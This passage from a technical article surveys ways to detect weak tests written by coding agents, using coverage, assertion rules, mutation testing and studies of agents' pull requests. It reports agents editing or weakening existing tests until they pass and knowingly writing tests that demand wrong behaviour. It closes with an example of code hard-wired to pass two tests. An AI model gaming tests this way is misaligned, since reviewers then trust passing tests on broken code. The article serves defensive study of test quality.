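If production code calls `post_refund`, a test with the first ledger passes, but the program crashes when it uses a real ledger. *The Problem with Mocks* (seanh, 2017) demonstrates the same failure with a class that calls a nonexistent method. The second ledger rejects the call because `create_autospec` copies the methods of the real class. It also copies their parameters, so a call with a missing argument fails too.

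A static rule can flag mocks of project classes that lack such a specification. A project can also change the default, as OpenStack's test library does by turning on `autospec` for `patch` unless a test overrides it.

Strict mocks can reject correct code. Many Python classes create some attributes only when an object is built, and `autospec` misses these when it inspects the class. A test that uses such an attribute then fails even though the real object has it. Developers can avoid this by basing the mock on an existing object instead of the class. Strict mocks can also accept incorrect code, because `autospec` replaces any attribute whose default value is `None` with an ordinary mock that accepts anything.

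### Missing modules and missing integration tests

A test can mock something that does not exist. Normally `patch` fails if it cannot find the module or function to replace, but with `create=True` it creates a missing function for the duration of the test. Python's documentation warns that this allows "passing tests against APIs that don't actually exist!" A test can also register a mock under the name of a missing module, so the production code imports the mock without an error.

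To catch both, a check can install the project's declared dependencies in a clean environment and try to import everything the tests replace. This will flag a library that runs only on special hardware, even though a mock may be the only way to test the code on an ordinary computer. It will also flag functions that a program creates while running, which `create=True` is meant to let tests mock.

Even accurate mocks leave the connections between real components untested. Meszaros therefore asks for at least one test that runs the code without a test double. A rule can list the components a function works with, find which ones each test replaces, and report functions that never run with a real component in any test. It has to examine the whole test suite, because a single test that mocks everything is normal. It will raise false alarms when a team keeps its integration tests, which run several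 real components together, in a separate repository.

### The missing ledger entry

In the refund example, the `MagicMock` hides the missing ledger entry because the test never checks whether the mock received one. `autospec` would not help, because it only rejects incorrect calls and there is no call to reject. The test also creates the mock inside the call to `refund` and does not give it a name, so it cannot inspect the mock afterwards. This version can:

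```python
def test_refund_writes_to_ledger():
    ledger = create_autospec(Ledger, instance=True)
    refund("A1", 40, clerk, ledger)
    ledger.write.assert_called_once_with("A1", 40)
```

The last line fails because `write` received no calls. If the agent then adds `ledger.write(order_id, amount)` to `refund`, the test passes. The real ledger might still reject the entry, for example if it records refunds as negative amounts. A test with a real ledger and a temporary database would reveal that.

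A rule should not require such an assertion for every mock. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) examined 4,652 test cases from 11 open-source Java projects. Only 41% of the test cases that used test doubles had an assertion about the calls, and developers checked a small share of the calls. Requiring one is more reasonable when the task names an effect, as in "Write each refund to the ledger".

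Agents may also write the wrong assertion. Ning and colleagues took 165 sets of tests, removed the mocks, their programmed answers and the assertions about calls, and asked models and agents to restore them. In Python, 48% of the agents' assertions about calls matched one in the reference tests, and the agents restored 42% of the reference assertions. In Java, the figures were 76% and 53%. All three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, which restored 72% of the Python assertions when prompted directly. Nearly all the tests the agents delivered passed, so a passing result did not reveal the mismatches.

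These percentages probably understate how well agents would do in an ordinary project. The researchers had removed the code of the real components, which an agent could normally read. An assertion can also differ from the reference and still be valid. The agents had only five minutes for each set of tests, although giving them ten did not bring their mocks closer to the reference.

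## Rules that find missing tests and weak assertions

If an agent writes no tests, a rule can detect this from the list of changed files. The agent may also write tests that run little of the new code, or that run it but check almost nothing. Finding these faults requires running the tests or reading their assertions.

### Changes without tests

The simplest rule flags any change that includes production files but no test files, using names and folders to tell them apart. It should first discard files in which only comments or blank lines changed, since those edits add nothing to test.

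This rule would flag about half of agents' pull requests that change production code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed production code, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed a test file. Some of the others may not have needed new tests. Among the Python pull requests without tests, 11.8% only reorganised existing code, which the project's older tests may already check, but 40.5% added features and 30.3% fixed bugs.

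People leave tests out too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that showed signs of an agent's involvement with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java projects. In a typical project, 55.0% of the agents' pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of other pull requests of the same size. Pooling all the projects almost eliminated the gap (60.1% against 59.4%), because agents were more active in projects that test less.

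The refund change passes this rule because it includes a test file. A stricter rule requires at least one changed test to call a changed function, either directly or through a helper. In a typical project, 57.5% of the agents' pull requests that changed both tests and production code met this stricter rule, as did 55.1% of other such pull requests. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers' tool could not trace every call. The refund change also passes the stricter rule, because its test calls `refund`.

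Both rules should ignore tests that never run. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) identified commits that added tests by searching for patterns that included `test.skip()` and `xtest`, which both mark a test to be skipped. A rule using the same patterns would accept a change whose only test is skipped.

### Coverage of the changed lines

Changed-line coverage is the share of the new code that the tests run. A tool runs the test suite, records which lines ran and compares them with the diff:

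```text
                         added lines that the tests ran
changed-line coverage = ---------------------------------
                         added lines that could have run
```

The tool counts only lines of production code, excluding blank lines and comments. If a change covers several files, the tool adds up their lines before dividing.

In the refund example, the two functions contain four statements, each on its own line. The test runs `return True`, the `if` and the final `return`, but not `raise PermissionError`, so coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Python tools usually also count the two `def` lines, which run when the program loads the file, so they would report 5 out of 6, or 83%.

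No test can reach the missed line unless it replaces `is_approved` with a mock, and anyone who investigates why will find the placeholder. But the placeholder itself counts as covered, and the missing ledger entry does not lower the figure because coverage counts only lines that exist. The agent could raise coverage to 100% by deleting `is_approved` and the check that calls it.

A team that enforces a coverage rule has to choose a minimum. The refund change would fail at 80% and pass at 70%. In a change this small, one line accounts for 25 percentage points, so a reviewer learns more from a list of the missed lines than from the percentage.

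Dipongkor and colleagues ran each project's test suite with and without the agent's changes to the tests. They did this for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. Many of the rest were unmerged, or came from projects that had few agent pull requests or that the researchers could not build.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
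| Pull requests that also changed tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| How many gained any coverage | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. The tests also missed more than half of the added `import` and definition lines in Python, most of which run as soon as a program loads the file. This suggests the tests never loaded many of the changed files. The agents may have written whole files that no test used, or parts of the test suites may not have worked in the researchers' setup.

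Most of the pull requests with tests gained no coverage. In Java, this was often because the existing tests already ran every changed line. A new test can still help in that case by checking the result more closely, which coverage does not measure. The Python result is more worrying because about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain had added new tests that ran no additional changed lines. Those pull requests would still have satisfied a rule that only looks for test files.

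Code that handles errors had some of the lowest coverage. The tests missed 81.0% of the added lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 82.3% of the lines that raise an error, such as the untested one in the refund example. The corresponding figures for Java were 86.0% and 67.5%, but the first is based on only 43 lines.

Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure changes written by people, so their figures do not show that agents test their code less thoroughly than people do. In 95 of their Java projects, Milanese and colleagues compared agents' pull requests that changed tests with other pull requests that did so. In a typical project, the test suite ran 51.3% of the new production lines in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find a gap in pull requests that changed only tests, where the agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in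 the classes they used, compared with 55.6% for the others. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation.

### Rating the assertions

Without its assertion, the refund test would still have 75% coverage. A rule can find tests that check nothing by counting the checks in each one. The Java comparison counted three kinds of check: assertions, verifications of the calls to a mock, and declarations that the test expects an error. It found no checks in 6.4% of the tests that agents added, compared with 10.6% of the other added tests. Some of these tests leave the checking to a helper. The researchers did not count checks inside helpers, which people used more often than agents did. A test without checks still fails if the code crashes, and its author may have wanted to test only that.

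The refund test has an assertion, but a weak one. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, built a classifier that rates assertions in Python tests as weak or strong. It works as follows:

1. Parse the test file into a syntax tree.
2. Visit every function call inside a function whose name starts with `test_`.
3. Take the name of the called function, such as `assertEquals`, and look it up in two lists.
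4. If the name is `assertTrue`, look at what is in the brackets. A plain variable makes the assertion weak. A comparison, a calculation or another function call makes it strong.
5. Count the weak and strong assertions and report each as a percentage.

| Rating | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Weak | `assertTrue`, `assertFalse`, `assertIs`, `assertIsNone`, `assertIn`, `assertNotIn`, `assertIsInstance`, `assertNotIsInstance` |
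| Strong | `assertEquals`, `assertNotEquals` and the versions for lists, dictionaries, sets and tuples; `assertRaises`, `assertRaisesRegex`, `assertLogs`; `assertGreater`, `assertGreaterEqual`, `assertLessEqual`, `assertAlmostEqual`, `assertNotAlmostEqual` |
| Unrecognised | Anything else, such as a project's own assertions or a misspelled name |

The lists are meant to separate assertions that accept many results from those that accept few. The researchers applied them to test files from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by agents and people. Of the recognised assertions, 88.1% were strong in the 24,941 files from people and 85.37% were strong in an equally large random sample of agents' files. The lists did not recognise 1.46% of all assertions in the people's files and 11.58% in the agents' sample. Results were similar across all 179,732 agent files, where 85.70% of recognised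 assertions were strong and 10.93% of all assertions were unrecognised.

These ratings depend heavily on how the author phrased the assertion. Going by the published steps and lists, the classifier would rate some possible refund assertions like this:

| Assertion | Rating |
|---|---|
| `assert result is not None` | Skipped or unrecognised |
| `self.assertIsNotNone(result)` | Weak |
| `self.assertTrue(result is not None)` | Strong |
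| `self.assertFalse(is_approved(clerk, 900))` | Weak |
| `self.assertTrue(is_approved(clerk, 900))` | Strong |

The first three make the same check. The fourth is the test the refund example needs, because it fails if a clerk can approve 900. The last one passes only if the clerk can approve 900, which breaks the rule about managers. It still counts as strong because `assertTrue` contains a function call, and the classifier does not check what that function does.

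The treatment of plain `assert` statements is a bigger problem for the comparison. Python's syntax tree represents `assert x == 5` as a statement, not a function call, so the steps above never reach it. Yet the paper lists plain `assert` under "unrecognised". Its limitations section says that the classifier could not parse assertions in the style of pytest, a popular testing tool that relies on plain `assert`, and that this invalidates a direct comparison.

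The figures also suggest that the classifier skipped plain `assert` statements. It recognised assertions in only 7% of the files from people and 16% of the sampled files from agents. If it had counted plain `assert` statements as unrecognised, the 1.46% would mean that people hardly ever write them. The 88.1% and 85.37% therefore describe the minority of files that use assertion methods and are poor evidence about Python tests in general.

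Jhanglani and colleagues take the higher share of unrecognised assertions as a sign that agents often use misspelled or nonexistent methods. But the category also includes legitimate assertions that a project defines itself, and may include checks on mocks such as `assert_called_once_with`. Running the tests would help to distinguish these from the invalid calls, because calling a method that does not exist normally raises an error.

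### Edge cases and unstable tests

The same program searched the tests for edge cases, unusual inputs that often expose faults. It looked at the values passed to every function call in a test and counted `None`, 0, −1, empty text and empty collections. Agents' files contained 0.62 kinds of edge case on average, compared with 0.32 in people's files. Zero appeared in 27.7% of cases for agents and 11.2% for people, and `None` appeared in 13.4% for agents and 8.3% for people.

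Two flaws in this search affect the results. It could never have matched −1, because the published rule looks for a single constant and Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1. The researchers describe the absence of −1 in both groups as a blind spot of both agents and people. The search also includes assertion calls, so it counts the zero in `assertEqual(len(errors), 0)` as an edge-case input, although that zero is the expected answer. It does not count the zero when the same check is written as `assert len(errors) == 0`. Since the classifier recognised assertion methods in more of the agents' files, some of the agents' lead may come from their style of assertion.

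The researchers also looked for signs of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although the code has not changed. Their program searched for waiting times, random numbers, file access, network access and use of the current time. Agents scored 0.41 on this measure and people 0.30, mostly because agents' tests used random numbers and files more often. The tests it found are only candidates, since a test that writes to its own temporary file can be stable. The researchers planned to run a sample of the candidates 100 times each, but the paper does not include a confirmed rate of flaky tests.

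### A better rule, and what it still misses

A rule for weak assertions should depend on what an assertion accepts, however the author wrote it:

```text
for each new or edited test:
    checks = assertions, expected errors and mock checks,
             in the test and in the helpers it calls
    if there are no checks:
        flag "no assertion"
    if every check only asks whether a value exists,
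       has the right type or counts as true:
        flag "weak assertions"
```

This version treats `assert x == 5`, `assertEqual(x, 5)` and `assertTrue(x == 5)` alike, and it flags the refund test. It needs an exemption for functions that can return only `True` or `False`, because `assertTrue` fully checks their return value.

The agent could satisfy the rule by writing `assert result["status"] == "refunded"`. This exact assertion would catch a status of "failed", but it would still pass on the current code, which returns "refunded" without refunding any money.

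An exact assertion can also demand the wrong answer. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, gives the example of a function that checks whether a credit card has expired. A card marked 09/26 is valid until the end of September 2026, but the function compares the date with the first of the month and rejects the card from 2 September. A model wrote this assertion for it:

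```python
assert is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 9, 16)) is True
```

The correct answer is `False`, but the model had taken the expected value from the faulty code. No rule about the form of the assertion can catch this, because a correct test would differ only in the expected value, and checking that value requires knowing when a credit card expires.

### Do agents write worse tests?

Researchers have also compared tests by counting test smells. A test smell is a pattern that makes a test hard to understand or maintain, such as a long row of assertions with nothing to show which one failed. The number of smells in a test is not a reliable measure of how well it finds faults.

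The results do not all agree. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,821 pull requests with agent involvement and 1,248 by people. All of them changed tests, and they covered four programming languages. The study counted ten kinds of smell before and after each pull request. Agents and people differed detectably in four kinds, but the differences were too small to matter in practice.

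In the larger Java study, most of the same researchers used a different detector, which covers 21 kinds of smell. This time they compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for size. Pull requests with agents added about 8 fewer smells on average than those without when they only added tests, but about 11 more when they modified tests. Both differences were borderline significant, and the researchers note that neither would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons they ran. When they compared individual tests instead of whole pull requests, both differences changed direction and were no longer statistically significant.

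The two units of analysis can give different results. A flaw in setup code that several tests share adds to the pull request's total, but it may not belong to any single test. A few very large pull requests can also dominate an average. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents' tests have more smells.

Yoshimoto and colleagues counted assertions instead. In nine TypeScript projects, the median test by an agent had two assertions and the median test by a person had one. They suggest that the extra assertions may check the code more thoroughly but may also make it harder to see which one failed. They counted a test as an agent's only if an agent had written every line, so a single correction by a developer moved the test to the human group.

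They also pooled the projects. The Java study found almost no difference within a typical project, where tests of the same length with at least one assertion averaged 2.39 assertions if they came from agents' pull requests and 2.36 if they came from others. The languages differ, so this does not refute the TypeScript result, but the mix of projects could explain part of it. The number of assertions is also a poor measure of their strength, since asserting twice that a result is not `None` checks no more than asserting it once.

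All of these studies except the large Java study drew on AIDev, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. None of them measured the mutation score, which would show more directly whether the tests detect faults.

### Edits to existing tests

When a change breaks an existing test, an agent can repair the code or edit the test until it passes. A rule can look for such edits by comparing every existing test before and after the change. It has to recognise renamed or moved tests, or it will report them as deleted.

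| Edit | What the rule looks for | When the edit is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | A test that no longer exists under any name | The task removed the feature |
| Skipped test | A new marker such as `@pytest.mark.skip` | The test needs hardware that is not always available |
| Removed assertion | An assertion with no replacement | The assertion moved to a helper or repeated another one |
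| Weakened assertion | `== "refunded"` became `is not None` | The exact value now varies from run to run |
| Changed expected value | The same assertion with a different answer | The task changed the required behaviour |

The last kind of edit is the hardest to judge. Suppose the refund project already had a test that a clerk cannot approve 900, and the agent made this edit:

```diff
-    assert is_approved(clerk, 900) is False
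+    assert is_approved(clerk, 900) is True
```

The rule can flag the edited line, but judging the edit requires knowing the task. If the task was to raise the limit from 500 to 1,000, the edit is correct and the old test would have been wrong. If the task was to add logging, the edit hides a broken approval check.

A rule that flags every removed or rewritten assertion would raise an alarm on about one in seven modified tests, whether or not an agent wrote the change. In a typical project in the Java study, agents' pull requests removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and other pull requests did so in 13.9%. These figures include assertions that became stricter.

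A narrower rule flags only tests that had at least one check and now have none. It flagged 458 (0.79%) of the tests that agents' pull requests modified and 1,658 (0.49%) of those that other pull requests modified. The losses were concentrated in a few projects. In most projects, agents' pull requests removed all the checks from a test less often than other pull requests did, but in seven projects they clearly did so more often. The researchers did not inspect the flagged tests, and some may have had their checks moved to a helper. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more than people do.

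There is less evidence about skipped tests. The earlier study of four languages counted them as one of its ten smells, but its published results for skipped tests by agents are identical, to the last digit, to those for another smell. One of the two rows was probably copied by mistake, so the figure for skipped tests is unreliable.

Whether a deleted test is a problem also depends on the rest of the change. Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 added ones in the Java pull requests where coverage could have risen but the agents' tests did not raise it. Some deletions are unavoidable because a test cannot work once the function it calls is gone. A rule can exempt a deleted test if the same change deleted every production function that the test called.

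Running the old tests on the new code helps sort the remaining edits. If an old test still passes, the agent did not need to edit it to make it pass, so the edit is more likely to be tidying. It can still weaken the test, however. If the old test fails, someone should check whether the task called for the new behaviour. This method works poorly when the change renames functions, since every test that uses an old name will fail.

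Rules about edits also miss tests that an agent should have edited but didn't. In a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026), described by Milanese and colleagues, three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. A rule can list the unchanged tests that call a changed function, but most of them will still be correct, so the list is more useful as a guide for a reviewer than as a reason to reject the change.

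## Changing the code to see whether the tests notice

Coverage shows which lines the tests ran, and the form of an assertion gives some idea of how much it checks. Mutation testing shows more directly whether the tests would catch a fault. A tool creates a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one small fault, and runs the tests on it. If they all pass, they would probably miss a similar mistake by an agent.

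### The procedure

The tool creates mutants with fixed rules called mutation operators. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the example of an operator that turns `if(x==y)` into `if(x!=y)`. Others swap plus and minus, change a number or delete a statement. In outline, the procedure is:

```text
run all tests on the original code
    leave out any test that fails
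    note which tests run which lines

for each place where an operator applies:
    copy the program and make that one change
    if the copy does not compile: discard it
    run the tests that reach the changed line
    if any test fails, crashes or hangs:
        record "killed"
    else:
        record "survived"
```

Tests that already fail have to be removed first, because they would also fail on every mutant and make every mutant look detected. The tool also needs a time limit, since an inserted fault can make a program run forever.

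The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests killed:

```text
                    mutants that the tests killed
mutation score = ------------------------------------
                  all mutants − equivalent mutants
```

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it.

### Five mutants of the refund code

The test in the refund example asserts only that the result is not `None`. Five mutants give these results:

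| Mutant | What happens in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The body of `refund` becomes `return None` | The assertion fails | Killed |
| The body of `refund` becomes `return {}` | An empty dictionary is not `None` | Survived |
| `is_approved` returns `False` | `refund` raises `PermissionError` | Killed |
| `if not is_approved(...)` becomes `if is_approved(...)` | `refund` raises `PermissionError` | Killed |
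| The status "refunded" becomes "failed" | The result is still not `None` | Survived |

The tests killed three of the five mutants, so the score is 60%. The assertion killed only one of them. The other two raise an error, which makes any test fail, so a test with no assertion would still score 40%.

A list of the surviving mutants is more useful than the percentage. Here it shows that the test accepts an empty answer and a wrong status. An agent could kill both by asserting that the result equals `{"status": "refunded"}`, which would raise the score to 100%.

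### Mutants that no test can kill

A sixth mutant could replace `raise PermissionError` with `pass`, which does nothing. Because `is_approved` never refuses anyone, the program would behave as before. The score stays at 60% if the tool excludes this mutant as equivalent, but falls to 50% if the tool counts it as a survivor. Once a real approval check replaces the placeholder, a test can kill this mutant, so here an equivalent mutant is a sign of unfinished code.

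No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that they usually make up about 10% to 15% of the mutants produced by tools that use fixed operators. A team therefore can't reach a score of 100% without removing them.

One workaround is to keep only the mutants that some test can kill. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) showed a language model the original function and the mutant, and asked for a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant. They discarded the mutant if the model did not produce such a test within a set number of attempts. This removes equivalent mutants, but also any real fault that the model could not expose.

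### Removing the whole body

A coarser kind of mutation removes all of a function's logic. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) illustrate it in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* with a class that stores a number, starting at 0. A test calls the class's `add` function to add 6, then asserts that the number is even. The test runs every line of the class, but it would also pass if `add` did nothing, because 0 is even too. They call a method (a function that belongs to a class) pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails when its logic is removed.

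To find pseudo-tested methods, a tool replaces one method body at a time with a default. The new body is empty if the method returns nothing; otherwise, the tool tries fixed return values, such as `true` and `false`, or 0 and 1. The method is pseudo-tested only if all the tests pass with every replacement. These replacements look just like the placeholders that agents leave, so the result shows whether the tests would pass with a placeholder there.

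Niedermayr and colleagues applied this to 14 Java projects. In projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, an average of 11.41% of the methods that the tests ran were pseudo-tested. In projects with system tests, which run the program as a whole, the average was 35.48%. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects and found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, with the share ranging from 1% to 46% across projects. Both studies predate coding agents, so tests written by people have this weakness too.

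One of the methods they found writes the same data to two outputs. Its test compared the outputs with each other, so it passed even when the method wrote nothing and both outputs were empty. In another project, a test called a comparison method on a list of word pairs but asserted nothing about the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the list was wrong.

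Removing a method's body can reveal a gap in the tests that ordinary mutants don't. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the tests killed all 69 ordinary mutants of a method called `load` because each crashed the program, but they passed when its body was removed.

Many pseudo-tested methods do not need better tests. The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 of them with Vera-Pérez and colleagues, and considered 30 worth the extra work. The other 71 included generated code, methods that format debugging messages, and methods too simple to need their own test. A gate that blocked every pseudo-tested method would often require tests that developers do not want.

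The refund change would pass this check. The tool that Vera-Pérez and colleagues built skips methods that only return a constant, since replacing one constant with another reveals little about the tests. A Python version with the same rule would skip `is_approved`, which is already a placeholder. It would not report `refund` either, because the test fails when the body becomes `return None`, and the tool reports a method only if no test fails.

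### Code that is not there

None of the mutants above reveals the missing ledger entry or the missing limit of 500, because the agent wrote no code for either and a tool can only mutate code that exists. If `refund` contained a line that wrote to the ledger, a tool could delete it, and the mutant's survival would show that no test checks the ledger. If `is_approved` compared the amount with 500, a tool could change the comparison to check whether any test fails.

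Leaving work out can raise the score. Suppose the agent had written both parts correctly but kept the same weak test. Deleting the ledger line would add one surviving mutant, because the test never checks the ledger. Changing "at most 500" to "less than 500" would add another, because the test only tries 40. The tests would then kill three of seven mutants, so the finished code would score 43%, compared with 60% for the unfinished code.

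Mutation testing also treats the current behaviour as correct, even when it is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues studied how a model writes tests for faulty code. They planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. The model saw the faulty code but not the correct version, and revised each test up to six times to make it pass.

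Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault. A test that passes only when the code gives the wrong answer can kill mutants as well as a sound test can, so it may raise the mutation score while making the fault harder to fix. The faults were artificial, and revising tests until they pass encourages this result, but coding agents commonly revise tests this way.

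### How agents' tests score

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three agents to write new ones. They then created up to 120 mutants per project and ran the agents' tests and the original human tests on them. Each cell below shows line coverage, then mutation score, in per cent.

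| Tests written by | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 98.1 / 89.1 | 89.4 / 74.6 | 90.4 / 81.6 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 96.3 / 84.1 | 86.9 / 68.2 | 90.6 / 80.4 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93.1 / 79.1 | 84.7 / 65.1 | 84.1 / 73.0 |
| People | 84.4 / 70.6 | 74.2 / 53.7 | 70.1 / 63.2 |

The mutation score is always roughly 7 to 20 percentage points lower than the coverage. The agents' tests scored higher than the human tests in every language, but their lead shrinks as projects grow. On projects of up to 1,000 lines, Codex's tests scored 84% and the human tests 67%. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, the two were about equal.

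The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Writing tests was their whole task, and they had no limit on how much text they could process. Much of Claude Code's lead also came from writing many tests. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of production code each, compared with 8.5 for human-written tests.

Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the function bodies with stubs that do nothing and measured the share of tests that still passed. The share was 13.5% for tests written by Claude Code, 12.3% for Cursor, 8.1% for Codex and 10.7% for people. The average for the three agents was about the same as the share for people, and the difference could be due to chance.

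A high score doesn't show that the tests expect the right answers. In a separate analysis of 675 runs with Codex, 75 (11.1%) ended with tests whose expected results were unsound. In some of those runs, the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong and still wrote a test that required it.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) is closer to ordinary work, because the agents wrote their tests while resolving reported problems in real Python projects. The researchers made 1,962 mutants of the code that the agents had patched. The agents' tests killed 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the versions of the same test files from before the agents' edits and 77.1% for held-out tests. The agents' tests therefore killed many more mutants than the earlier versions, but the mutants that only the agents' tests killed made up just 5.2% of the total. Where the agents had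 edited code unnecessarily, their tests and the held-out tests each killed just 31.2% of the mutants.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, because they depend on the code and the mutants as well as on the tests. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students who used a model to help write tests for code from an Apache library averaged 89%. The library's own tests scored 91%, far above the 71% for human tests of Python projects in the table, so the students' high score doesn't show that they write better tests than the agents.

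### Writing tests from the specification alone

In all these measurements, whoever wrote the tests could read or run the code. Egashira and colleagues gave agents only a specification, which better measures whether they can test for what a program should do. Each mutant in their benchmark breaks a single requirement in a correct program written in Rust, Go, C or C++. A test is valid if it passes on the correct program. Egashira and colleagues did not report coverage.

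| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

These mutants are deliberately hard to kill. For 73% of them, exactly one test in the reference suite fails, so an agent's tests have to cover nearly every requirement to score well. That explains part of the gap between these scores and those of Pasternak and colleagues. Unclear specifications seem to explain little of the gap, because also letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

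Mutants often survive because of familiar weaknesses in the tests. One mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that requested the right script, but it only checked that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands. Another mutant ignores the second file path when a program should accept several, and GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one path.

The agents would probably do worse with the documentation most projects have. On 30 applications, the researchers replaced their detailed specifications with the developers' own documentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

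Mutants based on requirements come closer to exposing missing behaviour, since one could violate the rule about the ledger. But creating such a mutant requires a correct program, which a developer checking an agent's unfinished change does not have.

### Targeted mutants at Meta

Meta uses a language model to create mutants for a particular concern instead of applying operators everywhere. Foster and colleagues describe its system, ACH, which they used to protect against privacy faults. It works in four steps:

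1. A model reads a class, its tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault, and plants a similar fault.
2. The system keeps the mutant only if it compiles and all existing tests pass.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. The model writes a test, which the system keeps only if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

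In late 2024, the team ran ACH on 10,795 classes from Meta's Android apps. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed and classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code. It then generated 571 tests from these. Of those tests, 277 added no line coverage, so anyone accepting tests only for extra coverage would have rejected them. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

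When the model called a mutant equivalent in step 3, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. With simple preprocessing, these figures rose to 95% and 96%. Mistakes at this step waste computing time but don't produce useless tests, because no test can pass step 4 with an equivalent mutant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes the same point about ACH. The system still relies on the current code being correct, since every test it keeps must pass on that code.

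### Running mutants only on the changed code

The time mutation testing takes is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time needed to run the relevant tests. Mutating only changed code helps, but a pull request can still produce many mutants. Charoosaei and colleagues mutated only the functions that each pull request modified and, where it changed a class, the class's other methods. They report 60,780 mutants for 145 pull requests, or about 420 each. If the tests took 30 seconds per mutant, an average pull request would need about three and a half hours on a single machine.

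A team can shorten the run by testing a random sample of mutants. Pasternak and colleagues set a limit of 120 mutants per project, and with that limit the same pull request would take an hour. Replacing whole function bodies is faster still, because it needs only one or two mutants per function. Niedermayr and colleagues could analyse an entire medium-sized project this way within a few hours.

Mutating only changed code can miss weakened tests. If an agent weakens an existing test but doesn't edit the function it tests, the tool won't mutate that function. The tool should therefore also mutate the functions that any edited test calls.

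### Mutation results as feedback to an agent

Some teams pass the surviving mutants back to the agent so it can improve its tests. Sharma and Garrote, in *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, call mutation testing one of the most useful signals in their team's work at Salesforce, but publish no figures. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a field report from the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives more detail.

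A developer had agents rebuild an internal analytics dashboard and write all its tests with little supervision. One file, `mappers.ts`, had no unit tests but still had 100% statement coverage, because a large acceptance test, which checks the application as a whole, happened to run its functions. Stryker, a mutation testing tool, found 13 surviving mutants in the file, meaning 13 deliberate changes to the code that made no test fail. A later mistake there could have broken a graph on the dashboard without any test failing.

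Stryker writes its results to a very large file, which could take up too much of a model's context window. The developer therefore had an AI write a script that lets the agent ask for the overall score, the files with the lowest scores or the lines with the most survivors. The script can also limit the results to changed files. The agent used this information to draw up a plan that put the most important gaps first.

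The report does not give mutation scores before and after, so it doesn't show how much the tests improved. The developer ran checks that needed less computing power continuously while the agent worked, but started mutation testing by hand because it needed so much. The report also sets aside the possibility that the tests enforce faulty behaviour, which the developer considers a much harder problem than finding tests that check too little.

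## Detecting code written only to pass its tests

An agent that can read the tests can write code to fit them. Suppose the developer in the refund example had supplied two tests of `is_approved`. In one, a clerk must be able to approve 40. In the other, a clerk must not be able to approve 900. The agent could pass both with this function:

```python
def is_approved(user, amount):
    if user["role"] == "clerk" and amount == 900:
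        return False
    return True
```

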